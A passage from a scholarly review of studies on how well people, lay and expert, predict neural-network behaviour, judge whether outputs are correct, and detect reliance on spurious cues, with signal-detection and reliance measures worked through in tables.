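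The researchers compared these predictions with measurements taken inside the network. To find the pattern for empathy, for example, they had the model answer questions under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold, averaged its internal activity in each case and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, $\mathbf{b}$, in the space of possible activity. They then took the activity $\mathbf{a}$ at the end of a participant's prompt and calculated how far it pointed in that direction:

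$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

A higher score means the prompt pushed the network further towards empathy. Karny and colleagues rescaled the scores and compared them with the predictions for 15 traits, counting opposites such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic" separately.

People predicted fairly well which prompts would produce more of a trait. For empathy, the correlation between prediction and score was .68. They were worse at predicting the amount, and were significantly off for 11 of the 15 traits. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than it scored, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias. But the largest error was in seriousness, which people underestimated, and they also expected the chatbot to be funnier and more casual than it scored. Those traits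 are neither good nor bad in themselves, so optimism can't explain all the errors.

The comparison is also indirect, because the scores measure activity inside the network, not what the chatbot said. When the researchers tested the scores on prompts written to express a trait at five strengths, the scores tracked the intended strength well for empathy and toxicity, moderately for sycophancy and poorly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. A score of 1 stood for the most extreme prompts the researchers had generated, but participants had no way of knowing that when they chose a number. Karny and colleagues accept that converting the ratings may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were. The evidence that people misjudge the direction of a prompt's effect is therefore much weaker than the evidence that their numbers don't match the scores.

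After making their predictions, about half of the participants saw the scores for their own prompt in a circular diagram. They liked the diagram and reported more trust in the chatbot than the other participants (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The rise in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so some of the gap may have been there from the start. Nobody predicted the traits again after seeing the diagram, so it is unknown whether seeing the network's internal activity would have made their predictions more accurate.

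## Can people tell when a network's answer is wrong?

Someone who has already seen a model's output has to decide whether to believe it, which is a judgement about correctness rather than a prediction. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) recorded people thinking aloud while they made such decisions.

The 26 participants were selected from 237 volunteers. Of the participants, 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning and another 31% had used it often, but none were experts on the tasks. Half read a short census profile and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read an online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. The AI was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, not a neural network.

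Participants first answered 16 cases alone, without having to think aloud. They then saw the same cases in a new order with the AI's answer, and thought aloud while choosing a final answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 16. For half of the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature, such as age or a word in the biography, had counted for or against the AI's answer. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each. Chen and colleagues scored the participants' final answers but did not ask them to predict the AI's output.

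### What people say when they overrule an AI

The protocols contained three kinds of intuition that could lead someone to overrule the AI. The first was a strong opinion about the answer itself. A participant who knew that some truck drivers earn a lot said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." The second was an opinion about which features should matter. One person objected that the AI had picked up on "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", which changed the meaning of the job title. The third was an idea about where AI systems fail. People grew suspicious when they saw that this one had been wrong on similar cases.

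The table shows how often people's final answer was right when the AI was wrong, split by whether they had been right working alone. It combines both tasks.

| Answer when working alone | With feature explanations | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |

When shown feature explanations, people gave up a right answer 18 times out of 31. The think-aloud protocols suggest some reasons. In eight of these cases, people said they had little sense of the answer and deferred to the AI. In six, they agreed with the explanation. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway.

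Similar cases helped more, mostly because they showed people that the AI could be wrong. In seven of the ten instances where people corrected both the AI and themselves, the AI had been wrong on both similar cases. But the similar cases also came with their true answers, so people also learned something about incomes and professions. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that anyone understood how the AI worked.

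Chen and colleagues caution that thinking aloud may have made people engage with the explanations more than they usually would, and that seeing each case twice may have strengthened their first opinions. The protocols show which thoughts accompanied a decision, but can't isolate the effect of any one intuition or establish what caused the decision. The coders did not know whether a decision was right when they coded it, which is a strength of the analysis.

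### A high score with almost no discrimination

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), an older experiment, shows that a study can easily overstate how well people judge a network. The researchers recruited 50 lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for each combination of task and explanation method. Participants did not think aloud. In one task, they saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of a network's output, and rated how confident they were that the output was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that people would have to rely on the explanation.

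With heatmaps from Grad-CAM, people believed 72.4% of the correct outputs. That sounds like success, but they also believed 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

Psychologists separate these two numbers with signal detection theory. Here, a hit means accepting a correct output and a false alarm means accepting an incorrect one. If $H$ and $F$ are the rates of hits and false alarms, a person's ability to tell the two kinds of output apart is

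$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the Grad-CAM heatmaps,

$$d' = z(.724) - z(.672) \approx 0.59 - 0.45 \approx 0.15$$

A $d'$ of 0 means people can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. With a $d'$ of 0.15, someone with no bias towards either response would be right about 53% of the time if half the outputs were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The 72.4% mostly reflects a general willingness to say "correct". This calculation uses group averages, which can slightly underestimate $d'$ if some participants are much more trusting than others, but only a large correction would turn 0.15 into a useful level of skill.

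A second task in the same project shows that people can identify a network's answer without being able to tell whether it is right. Participants saw four possible species, still unnamed, each with its own Grad-CAM heatmap. When the network was wrong, they identified the species it had predicted 53.6% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They picked the true species only 26.4% of the time.

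### Judging by one's own answer

If people know something about the subject, they can compare the model's answer with their own. In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. For example, people are more likely to reject a valid argument if it concludes that no birds can fly than if it concludes that no cats can fly. González and colleagues applied the idea to studies of explanations, where people may judge a model by their own beliefs.

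Without explanations, people in the reading experiment tended to predict the true answer even when the network followed a crude rule. When the words that had most influenced the network were highlighted, they tended to predict the network's answer instead. With the simpler of two highlighting methods, people predicted the network's answer 69% of the time and the true answer 6% of the time. However, the highlights stayed on the screen during each prediction, so people may have copied the highlighted words without working out the rule.

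Belief bias also affected which method looked better. On an accurate network, people correctly predicted 84% of answers with the more elaborate method and 79% with the simpler one. On the crude network, where their own answers were little use, they correctly predicted 58% with the elaborate method and 69% with the simpler one. Researchers who tested only the accurate network would have recommended the elaborate method, even though it did worse when people had to set their beliefs aside.

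In a correctness judgement, comparing the output with your own answer is perfectly sensible, but it works only as well as your own knowledge. Suppose there are two labels, and a person names the true one with probability $q$, regardless of whether the model is right. If they accept the model's output whenever it matches their own answer, then

$$H = q, \qquad F = 1 - q$$

Someone who answers correctly 90% of the time and accepts only outputs that match their own answers would accept 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones, if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. They could do this without knowing anything about the model. In practice, the two will often make the same mistake, because an input such as a blurred photograph is hard for both, and the person cannot catch a mistake they share with the model.

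In a transcript, belief bias appears when experts talk about the world without mentioning the model. An expert asked to predict the snow classifier's label might say, "That's a husky, so it'll say husky." This shows a bias because the expert was asked what the classifier will say but instead worked out what the animal is. When judging a label they have already seen, the same expert might say, "It says wolf, but that's a husky, so it's wrong." That reasoning is sound, but it isn't evidence that the expert understands the classifier.

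### Judging by an agreeable explanation

People may also compare the explanation with the reasons they would have given. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this "explanation confirmation bias". If a heatmap highlights the same words a person would have highlighted, they may think better of the explanation and may then accept the answer it supports.

The main experiment had 136 lay participants, who did not think aloud. Each read eight short passages, each with a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong. Most participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a sentence of text, which always supported the answer given. They were told that everything came from an AI, although people had produced some of the answers and explanations.

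Participants accepted 515 of 544 correct answers and 261 of 544 wrong ones. No type of explanation significantly changed accuracy, and people without explanations did about as well as those with the best ones.

The evidence for the bias itself is indirect. People rated human-made highlights higher than those from one of the machine methods, but only when the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues suggest that readers agreed on which words ought to matter and gave higher ratings to highlights that matched. They also noticed this habit in themselves while checking the material. Participants who trusted the AI more were less accurate, but this is partly due to the study's design, since trust is bound to reduce accuracy when half of the answers are wrong.

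An expert showing this bias might say of the snow classifier, "It's lit up the muzzle, which is where I'd look, so it's probably right." The remark is about the explanation, not the label, so a coder can distinguish it from belief bias. "Yes, that looks right" could reflect either bias, and the coder should mark it as unclear.

The same habit can make people reject correct outputs. In the sessions run by Chen and colleagues, the AI and the person's earlier answer were both right in 95 cases with feature explanations. People switched to a wrong answer in six of them, mainly because they disagreed with some detail of the explanation. One participant complained that "the weight for occupation is not high enough". When people were shown similar cases instead of feature explanations, nobody switched away from a right answer that the AI shared.

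### Checking the output directly

People can check some outputs without knowing the answer in advance or understanding the model. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) surveyed 86 programmers about assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated condition. The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

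Ten more developers then thought aloud while judging five assertions each. This is one of the few studies in which people with relevant expertise thought aloud while making scored judgements of a neural network's outputs, although they did not predict the outputs. The developers compared parts of the assertion with the description of the program, traced its logic, or tried out examples. One said, "let me think if I can break this." At other times they relied on intuition. One concluded, "I can't think of how I'm not right."

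The developers made 50 judgements about assertions, of which 11 were wrong. Intuition played a part in 12 judgements, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. This doesn't show that intuition causes mistakes, because developers may have used it when an assertion was hard to check. The researchers deliberately included three programs on which the survey respondents had done especially unevenly, so the error rate is a poor guide to how often developers misjudge assertions in general.

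The transcripts can show which experts tested an output and which only found it plausible. If two experts both say "correct", there is much better reason to believe the one who tried to construct a counterexample.

### Doctors and card players

Studies of experts judging a network in their own field are harder to find. *XALIGN* (2026) asked two visualisation experts and one expert on meteorological data to think aloud about a model's reliability, but did so to gather initial feedback on a tool. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) scored experts' decisions but did not ask them to think aloud.

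The 12 experts were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs and chose between melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They had a second opinion from a neural network, which first estimated whether the image showed each of 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque", and then based its diagnosis on those estimates. The experts could see the estimates and adjust them with sliders to see whether the diagnosis changed. Half of the experts also had heatmaps.

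The network was right on 70% of the photographs and the experts on 78.3%. The experts agreed with the network's initial diagnosis 77.5% of the time. With only two possible diagnoses, these totals imply that they accepted roughly 90% of its correct diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones. These are estimates, since Furby and colleagues did not report the two rates separately.

The experts did more than copy the network, but the study had no group of experts working without it, so they might have scored 78% alone. They were right more often on melanoma (88.3%) than on the harmless growths (68.3%), perhaps because missing a cancer is the worse mistake. If so, some may have accepted a diagnosis of melanoma out of caution, without being convinced it was correct.

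In the part of the project that studied non-experts, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from similar networks. Some had a network that chose the best move about 99% of the time in testing, and others had one that did so about 81% of the time.

| | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 104 |
| Task | Skin diagnosis | Blackjack |
| Accuracy without the network | Not measured | 74.4% (first game only) |
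| Accuracy with the network | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Comparison group without explanations | No | Yes |
| Agreement with the network when people used the sliders | Lower | Higher |

Lay players who saw the concepts made significantly better moves than those who saw only the advice, but the sliders did not significantly improve their moves further. Players with the accurate network still did worse than the network would have done alone, probably because many preferred their own strategy.

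The last row of the table shows that experts agreed with the network's initial diagnosis on 65.6% of photographs when they moved the sliders and 81.8% when they didn't. Lay players who moved the sliders ended up agreeing with the network more. Furby and colleagues suggest that experts used the network as a second opinion, while unsure players may have followed it. But the two groups did different tasks with networks of different quality. People also chose when to use the sliders, and an expert who already doubted a diagnosis had more reason to use them.

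### Knowing the answer or understanding the model?

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people who had taught before rated teaching videos, then saw an AI's scores for the same videos. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones that viewers could identify as false from the video alone. The participants, who did not think aloud, clearly disagreed with 44% of the false scores and 10% of the accurate ones.

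The table puts these results on the same scale. Several of the rates are calculated from published counts or totals. The figures for Chen and colleagues cover only the income task, which had two possible answers.

| Study | What people judged | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (Grad-CAM) | Unnamed bird species | 72% | 67% | 0.15 |
| Chen and colleagues (feature explanations) | Income | 86% | 82% | 0.2 |
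| Kaufman and Murali (survey) | Assertions about code | 74% | 51% | 0.6 |
| Chen and colleagues (similar cases) | Income | 91% | 62% | 1.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | Scores for teaching videos | 90% | 56% | 1.1 |
| Furby and colleagues (experts) | Skin diagnoses | About 90% | About 50% | 1.3 |
| Pafla and colleagues | Answers about a passage | 95% | 48% | 1.7 |

In every row, people accepted about half or more of the wrong outputs. They did best when the passage in front of them contained the answer, and worst when the researchers had hidden the names they needed to use their own knowledge. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern suggests that people catch errors mostly by knowing or finding the answer. Ford and Keane's results with familiar and unfamiliar numerals suggest the same.

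People who rely on their own knowledge can also reject a correct output. In one video that Dong and colleagues used, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 teachers accepted this when they rated the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI had flagged the mistake. A teacher who judged the AI by their own rating would have mistaken its correct criticism for an error.

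To find out whether a domain expert is using knowledge of the subject or of the model, researchers need trials on which the model is wrong and the expert, working alone, has made the same mistake. On these trials, the expert can't detect the error by comparing the model's answer with their own, because the two match.

Suppose an expert mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf, and then sees that the snow classifier has also labelled it "wolf". An expert who knows nothing about the classifier will take this as confirmation. An expert who has discovered the snow rule will realise that the classifier would have labelled either animal "wolf", so its agreement is not evidence that the animal is a wolf. But this expert still doesn't know that the animal is a husky, and may also answer that the label is correct. A yes-or-no question could therefore fail to detect their understanding of the classifier.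 It would be better to ask experts to rate their confidence that the animal is a wolf before and after they see the label. The first expert should become more confident, while the second expert's confidence should barely change, and they might mention that the classifier would choose "wolf" anyway because of the snow.

In the income task run by Chen and colleagues, when a person working alone and the AI were both wrong, they had necessarily given the same answer. People who were shown feature explanations corrected this shared mistake in 1 of 25 trials. People who were shown similar cases corrected it in 6 of 21, and in 5 of those 6 the AI had been wrong about both of the similar people shown. They had learned where the AI tended to fail, which is useful but different from knowing how it reached its answers.

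This analysis isn't possible for the dermatologists, because they saw the network's diagnosis before giving their own. They accepted a wrong diagnosis about 18 times in 120 judgements, and there is no way to tell which of those mistakes they would have made without seeing the network's answer.

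## Can people tell when a network relies on a bias?

This judgement is harder to score than the other two because researchers often don't know the right answer. They can check an output prediction by running the network, and a correctness judgement by looking up the true label, but no label records which features an output depended on. Even when researchers plant a bias, the network may rely on the planted cue heavily, slightly or not at all. Suppose every wolf in a set of training photographs stands in snow but also has a distinctive muzzle. A network could learn the muzzle and ignore the snow. An expert who said "it isn't using the snow" would then be right, but a researcher who scored answers by what was in the photographs would mark that answer wrong.

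Researchers therefore have to measure reliance in the trained network, by changing the cue and nothing else.

### Measuring reliance

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on images to which they had added a cue. In a set of hand X-rays, for instance, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. To measure reliance, they took images that had no tag and that the network did not label "pre-puberty", added the tag, and counted how many switched to that label:

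$$\text{Spurious score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x + c$ is the image $x$ with the cue $c$ added, $f$ gives the network's label, and $j$ is the label paired with the cue in training. The snow classifier would score 1, because it would label every husky on grass a "wolf" if someone replaced the grass with snow. Adebayo and colleagues called a network biased if it scored above .85, and normal if it scored below .1 for every cue and label they tested. A network that gave the tag's label to half the tagged images would fit neither definition.

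Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, needed a finer measure because their network used several features to different degrees. They generated their images with Two4Two, software that draws two invented animals, each made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs shifted inwards and a Stretchy has it shifted outwards, but in a few animals the legs are too close to the middle to show which it is. In these cases, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so that colour helped to tell them apart. They also linked block shape to the animal, but only where the legs were already enough to identify it. Background and posture varied at random.

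They trained a network that labelled 96.7% of test images correctly, then changed one attribute at a time and compared its outputs.

| Attribute | Link to the animal in the training data | Outputs that flipped | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Defines the animal | 41.68% | .933 |
| Colour | Adds information | 7.08% | .751 |
| Block shape | Adds no information | 3.92% | .307 |
| Bending | None | 3.64% | .000 |
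| Background | None | 2.64% | .006 |

The flip rates alone would make a poor answer key. Changing the colour flipped 7.08% of outputs, but changing the irrelevant background still flipped 2.64%, and shape and bending were almost level. The last column separates them because it takes the direction of each change into account. The network gives each image a score, and the sign of the score decides the label. Sixt and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the change in score, $\Delta y$, from the change in the attribute. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\Delta y$ that the line accounts for:

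$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\Delta y - \widehat{\Delta y})^2}{\sum (\Delta y - \overline{\Delta y})^2}$$

where $\widehat{\Delta y}$ is the line's prediction and $\overline{\Delta y}$ is the average change.

Suppose making two animals bluer raises their scores by 0.7 and 0.9, and making two others redder by the same amount lowers theirs by 0.7 and 0.9. A line predicting the change in score from the change in colour fits well, with an $R^2$ of .98. Now suppose a bluer background raises one score by 0.8 and lowers another by 0.8, and a redder background also raises one and lowers another by 0.8. The average size of the change is again 0.8, but knowing how the background changed doesn't help predict whether the score will rise or fall, so $R^2$ is 0. An output close to the borderline can flip in either case.

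The results for shape also show why people's answers can't be checked against the training data. Shape added no information beyond what the legs provided, yet the network used it to some extent.

$R^2$ measures how consistent an effect is, not how large, so an attribute with a tiny but perfectly regular effect would score 1. It can also miss an attribute whose effect depends on something else, such as a background that matters only when it matches the animal. Participants who called the background relevant were wrong by this answer key, even though changing the background flipped about one output in 38.

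### What people concluded about the invented animals

Sixt and colleagues used invented animals so that nobody could use knowledge of real ones. Their participants were lay people with academic degrees, recruited online and trained with three short videos. Participants studied 50 images and then answered five questions of the form "How relevant is the animal's colour for the system?", choosing "relevant" or "irrelevant" and writing a short reason. They did not think aloud or predict outputs.

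The first study tested whether the biases were hard enough to find. Fifty people saw a plain grid of images, sorted by how strongly the network leaned towards Peeky or Stretchy. In the main study, 240 people each saw this grid, counterfactuals or concepts. Each row of counterfactuals showed an animal changing gradually from one label to the other. The concepts were patterns that an algorithm had found in the network's activity, shown as groups of images with highlighted regions. The researchers dropped 7 people from the first study and 48 from the main study, mostly because their written answers suggested a serious misunderstanding or little effort. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the rest.

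| Attribute (correct answer) | Grid, first study (43 people) | Grid, main study (71) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 86.0 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 48.8 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 74.4 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 86.0 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
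| All five | 73.4 | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid, which only showed people what the network had answered. Counterfactuals raised the share of people who correctly called colour relevant from 59.2% to 82.3%, but they also raised the share who wrongly called the background relevant from 4.2% to 21.0%. The signal detection measure $d'$, which reflects how well people told the two apart, was about 2.0 with the grid and about 1.7 with counterfactuals. For these two attributes, the counterfactuals seem mainly to have made people more willing to call an attribute relevant.

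The participants' written reasons help explain this. Among those who saw counterfactuals, 21 noticed the background changing slightly, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure the change and found that the background shifted by an average of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. The participants had noticed a real change, but it had little to do with the network's decision.

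Another common mistake was to expect a rule without exceptions. One person dismissed colour because there were both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others could accept some exceptions and wrote that Peekies were "more likely" to be blue. Without the written reasons, it would have looked as if the first group had overlooked the colours.

People who saw concepts did worse on every attribute than the 50% expected from guessing, and about four in five called the background relevant. Many expected the display to highlight all of a relevant feature every time. But the highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't separate its colour from its shape. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's score (.21 to .34), so they gave even a careful reader little information.

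An earlier version of the experiment, in *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021), gave a similar result for the plain grid. Of 30 participants, 83% recognised that the network used the position of the limbs, but only 43% recognised a colour bias.

These experiments provide little evidence about domain experts, because the animals were designed so that anyone could learn them in minutes. Judging whether a network relies on a bias also involves deciding whether it should use a feature, but participants only had to say whether it did. Leg position is a legitimate way to tell the animals apart, and "relevant" was the correct answer for it too. With X-rays, it takes a domain expert to know that a hospital tag has no medical meaning.

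### Finding a bias or confirming one

Every question in Two4Two named an attribute, so nobody had to think of colour unprompted. Confirming a suggested bias is a different task from finding one, and small changes in wording can turn one into the other. Here are four ways of asking about the snow classifier:

| Question | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| "How do you think the classifier decides?" | Nothing |
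| "Does it use anything it shouldn't?" | There may be a bias |
| "Does the background matter?" | Where the bias may be |
| "Does it rely on snow?" | The cue itself |

An expert who had never thought of snow could get the last question right by guessing, or by assuming that the researcher had a reason to ask. The first question is much harder to get right by guessing, but its answers are harder to mark, because a coder has to decide whether "something about the light areas" counts as finding the snow.

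In a spoken session, a casual remark can have the same effect. Suppose an expert is puzzling over a husky that the network labelled "wolf", and the researcher asks, "What about the background?" The expert remembers the earlier photographs and says, "Oh, it's the snow." The transcript now contains the right cue in the expert's own words, although they might never have mentioned it without the question. Coders should therefore record who first raised each cue.

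Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect of warning people about possible misleading cues. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group and not the other. Participants saw heatmaps, concept scores from TCAV, the training images with the most influence on an output, or no explanation. They gave a reason for each rating but did not think aloud or predict outputs. The table gives the median ratings.

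| Explanation | Not warned: normal network | Not warned: biased network | Warned: normal network | Warned: biased network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that only concept scores worked, and only with a warning, because people rejected the biased network only in that condition. But with concept scores, the warning lowered the median ratings of both networks and left the gap between them at one point. This looks more like general caution than better detection of the bias, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show which interpretation is right.

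Whether someone would recommend a model is also an indirect measure of whether they have noticed its bias. In pilot studies for Two4Two, Sixt and colleagues found that people would call a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

In the same project's computed results, heatmaps usually highlighted a hospital tag when a network relied on it, but they often highlighted the tag when a network ignored it too. Neither heatmaps nor concept scores reliably revealed a network's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown and argues that some of them may be effective.

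Practitioners with several tools face the same difficulty. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a network that recognised ten species of bird. Seven had more than four years' experience of building image models, and six had little or none. The researchers had chosen the training photographs to create several faults. For example, a cactus appeared in every picture of a Gila woodpecker and in no others. Participants had heatmaps, lists of the features the network used, and notes on how an ornithologist would recognise each species. They explained aloud what they were doing, which is closer to giving reasons than to thinking aloud in the strict sense. The researchers scored the faults participants found but did not ask them to predict the network's outputs.

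A participant earned one point for describing a fault and suggesting a suitable fix, or half a point for describing the fault alone. The average score was 3.5, and the best participants scored 7. More experienced people generally found more faults, but three of the most experienced found fewer than two, partly because they didn't want to look for faults by examining features.

Participants tended to miss faults that still produced correct outputs. If the network labels a hooded merganser correctly because there is water in the picture, a table of errors won't show the fault. Most participants started from the errors, and Balayn and colleagues report that people did not think of these hidden faults "except when nudged". A few came across them while investigating something else. One participant decided after seeing a handful of pictures that the network was biased towards colour in general,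 found more pictures that seemed to fit and stopped looking for other faults.

The score of 3.5 combines finding failures with confirming them, because participants first explored freely and the researchers then took them through four specific failures. Explaining a failure that a researcher has pointed out takes skill, but it doesn't show that the participant would have noticed it at work. Separate scores for the two parts of the session would have shown how well participants found failures on their own.

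### When everyone says "biased"

Myers, Freed and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Neural Network Bias to Non-Experts Through Interactive Counterfactual Examples*, asked six experts to decide whether a neural network for assessing loan applications was biased. Two specialised in AI and machine learning, two were directors of user-experience research, one was a professor of sociology and one was a researcher in human-computer interaction. The experts did not predict the network's outputs, but thought aloud for up to 20 minutes while using a tool that switched the gender on every application and showed how the network's scores changed.

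The tool grouped similar applications and placed each group higher or lower on the screen according to its average score. Experts usually looked first at how the groups moved after the switch, then at the scores, which they treated as firmer evidence. Some also found a more detailed display that showed, for instance, how a set of men scored before and after being changed to women. One expert never found it because it appeared only when the cursor was over an arrow.

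The experts were confused about how the tool formed the groups. It put applications together if they produced similar activity inside the network, but its captions described each group by features such as income. The two AI specialists were more likely to work this out. Several experts were also unsure whether applications stayed in their group after the switch, until an animation showed the applications moving.

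All six experts concluded that the network was biased. To keep them from assuming this, the researchers had told them that there were two versions, one biased and one not. But there was only one network, and the tool's only counterfactual was a change of gender. Without an unbiased version, the study measured hits but not false alarms. Experts who called every network biased would have produced the same result, with a $d'$ of 0. *HIVE* avoided this problem by including both correct and incorrect outputs.

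With an unbiased version, the researchers would also have had to decide how much change counts as bias. Almost any network that takes gender as an input will give slightly different scores when someone switches it, so an expert who takes any change on the screen as proof of bias would call nearly every such network biased. Myers and colleagues planned to include unbiased data in later versions.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) did make this comparison in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, with 818 online participants who were mostly not experts. Participants saw a model's loan decisions, with charts explaining them, and answered questions about how the model worked, whether it was fair and how much they trusted it. They did not think aloud, and the model used decision trees rather than a neural network. It approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

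People who understood the model better trusted it less ($r = -.28$). Perceived bias accounted for most of this relationship. Each extra point on the comprehension score was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust, giving an indirect effect of about $-0.63$ ($0.27 \times -2.35$). The remaining direct link between comprehension and trust (0.05) was not significant.

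Three further experiments each changed one thing. The table shows the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to a chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | -0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | -0.16 | -0.33 | +0.44 |
| Making the display more complicated, with the same biased model | -0.07 | -0.27 | +0.20 |

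People saw less bias in the fairer model, so their judgements reflected more than suspicion. But a more complicated display of the same biased model lowered perceived bias almost as much as switching to the fairer model did. Someone who sees only one display of one model can't tell how much of their impression comes from the model rather than the display. Some participants also thought the fairer model was discriminatory because sex and age were listed among its inputs.

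The study also defined fairness by approval rates rather than by what a model relied on. Its fairer model had to approve men and women at similar rates, and likewise older and younger people. A model could ignore sex and still approve fewer women because it relied on something related to sex, such as working hours. Another model could use sex to bring the rates closer together. A study therefore needs to decide whether it is scoring people on judging if a model is fair or if its output depends on sex.

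### How much could an explanation reveal?

If people fail to detect a bias, the explanation may have contained too little information, or they may have failed to use it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal judge could do. Such a judge knows how often each explanation goes with each state of the world and always chooses the best answer. The value of a signal $V$, such as an explanation, is the improvement it allows:

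$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V = v\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $a$ is the judge's answer, and $u$ is the score for giving that answer in that state. The second term is the best score possible without the signal.

Suppose a classifier is equally likely to rely on snow or not, so guessing scores 50%. An explanation mentions the background for 80% of outputs if the classifier relies on snow and 20% if it doesn't. An ideal judge who sees one explanation will answer "snow" only if it mentions the background, and will be right 80% of the time. The explanation therefore raises the best possible score by 30 percentage points. If experts with the same explanation score 60%, they have left most of the information unused. If they score 78%, training them better would hardly help, and the researchers need a better explanation.

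Guo and colleagues applied this to SAE features. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. A judge then had to decide which model had continued each piece of text, with or without descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features. For an ideal judge, adding features helped up to the third, by which point they carried nearly all the useful information.

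The judge in the behavioural test did much worse than the ideal one. Its accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with three features, 3 points with four and 4 points with five. It kept improving after the ideal judge had stopped, which suggests that it was not using all the information in the first three features.

However, this judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, simulating human decisions, and the same model had written the descriptions of the features. An interpretability researcher might find those descriptions vaguer than the model did, or notice a pattern it missed. Also, only the instructions for the version with SAE features began by giving the judge the role of a security analyst, so part of the small improvement could come from the wording.

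Both versions asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which named the planted bias. The audit therefore measured how much SAE features help a judge confirm a suspicion of toxicity. To test whether the features help a judge discover the bias, the researchers could ask an open-ended question about what, if anything, is unusual about the model's training. The judge would then have to recognise a description of insults or threats as a sign of the training data, without being told to look for toxicity.

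## What have sessions with interpretability researchers found?

Interpretability researchers have mostly taken part in studies of tools for inspecting networks. These studies record how people use and rate a tool, but rarely test whether those people can predict what the network does. Only one of the six main examples scored people's predictions, and those were about activity inside the network, not its output.

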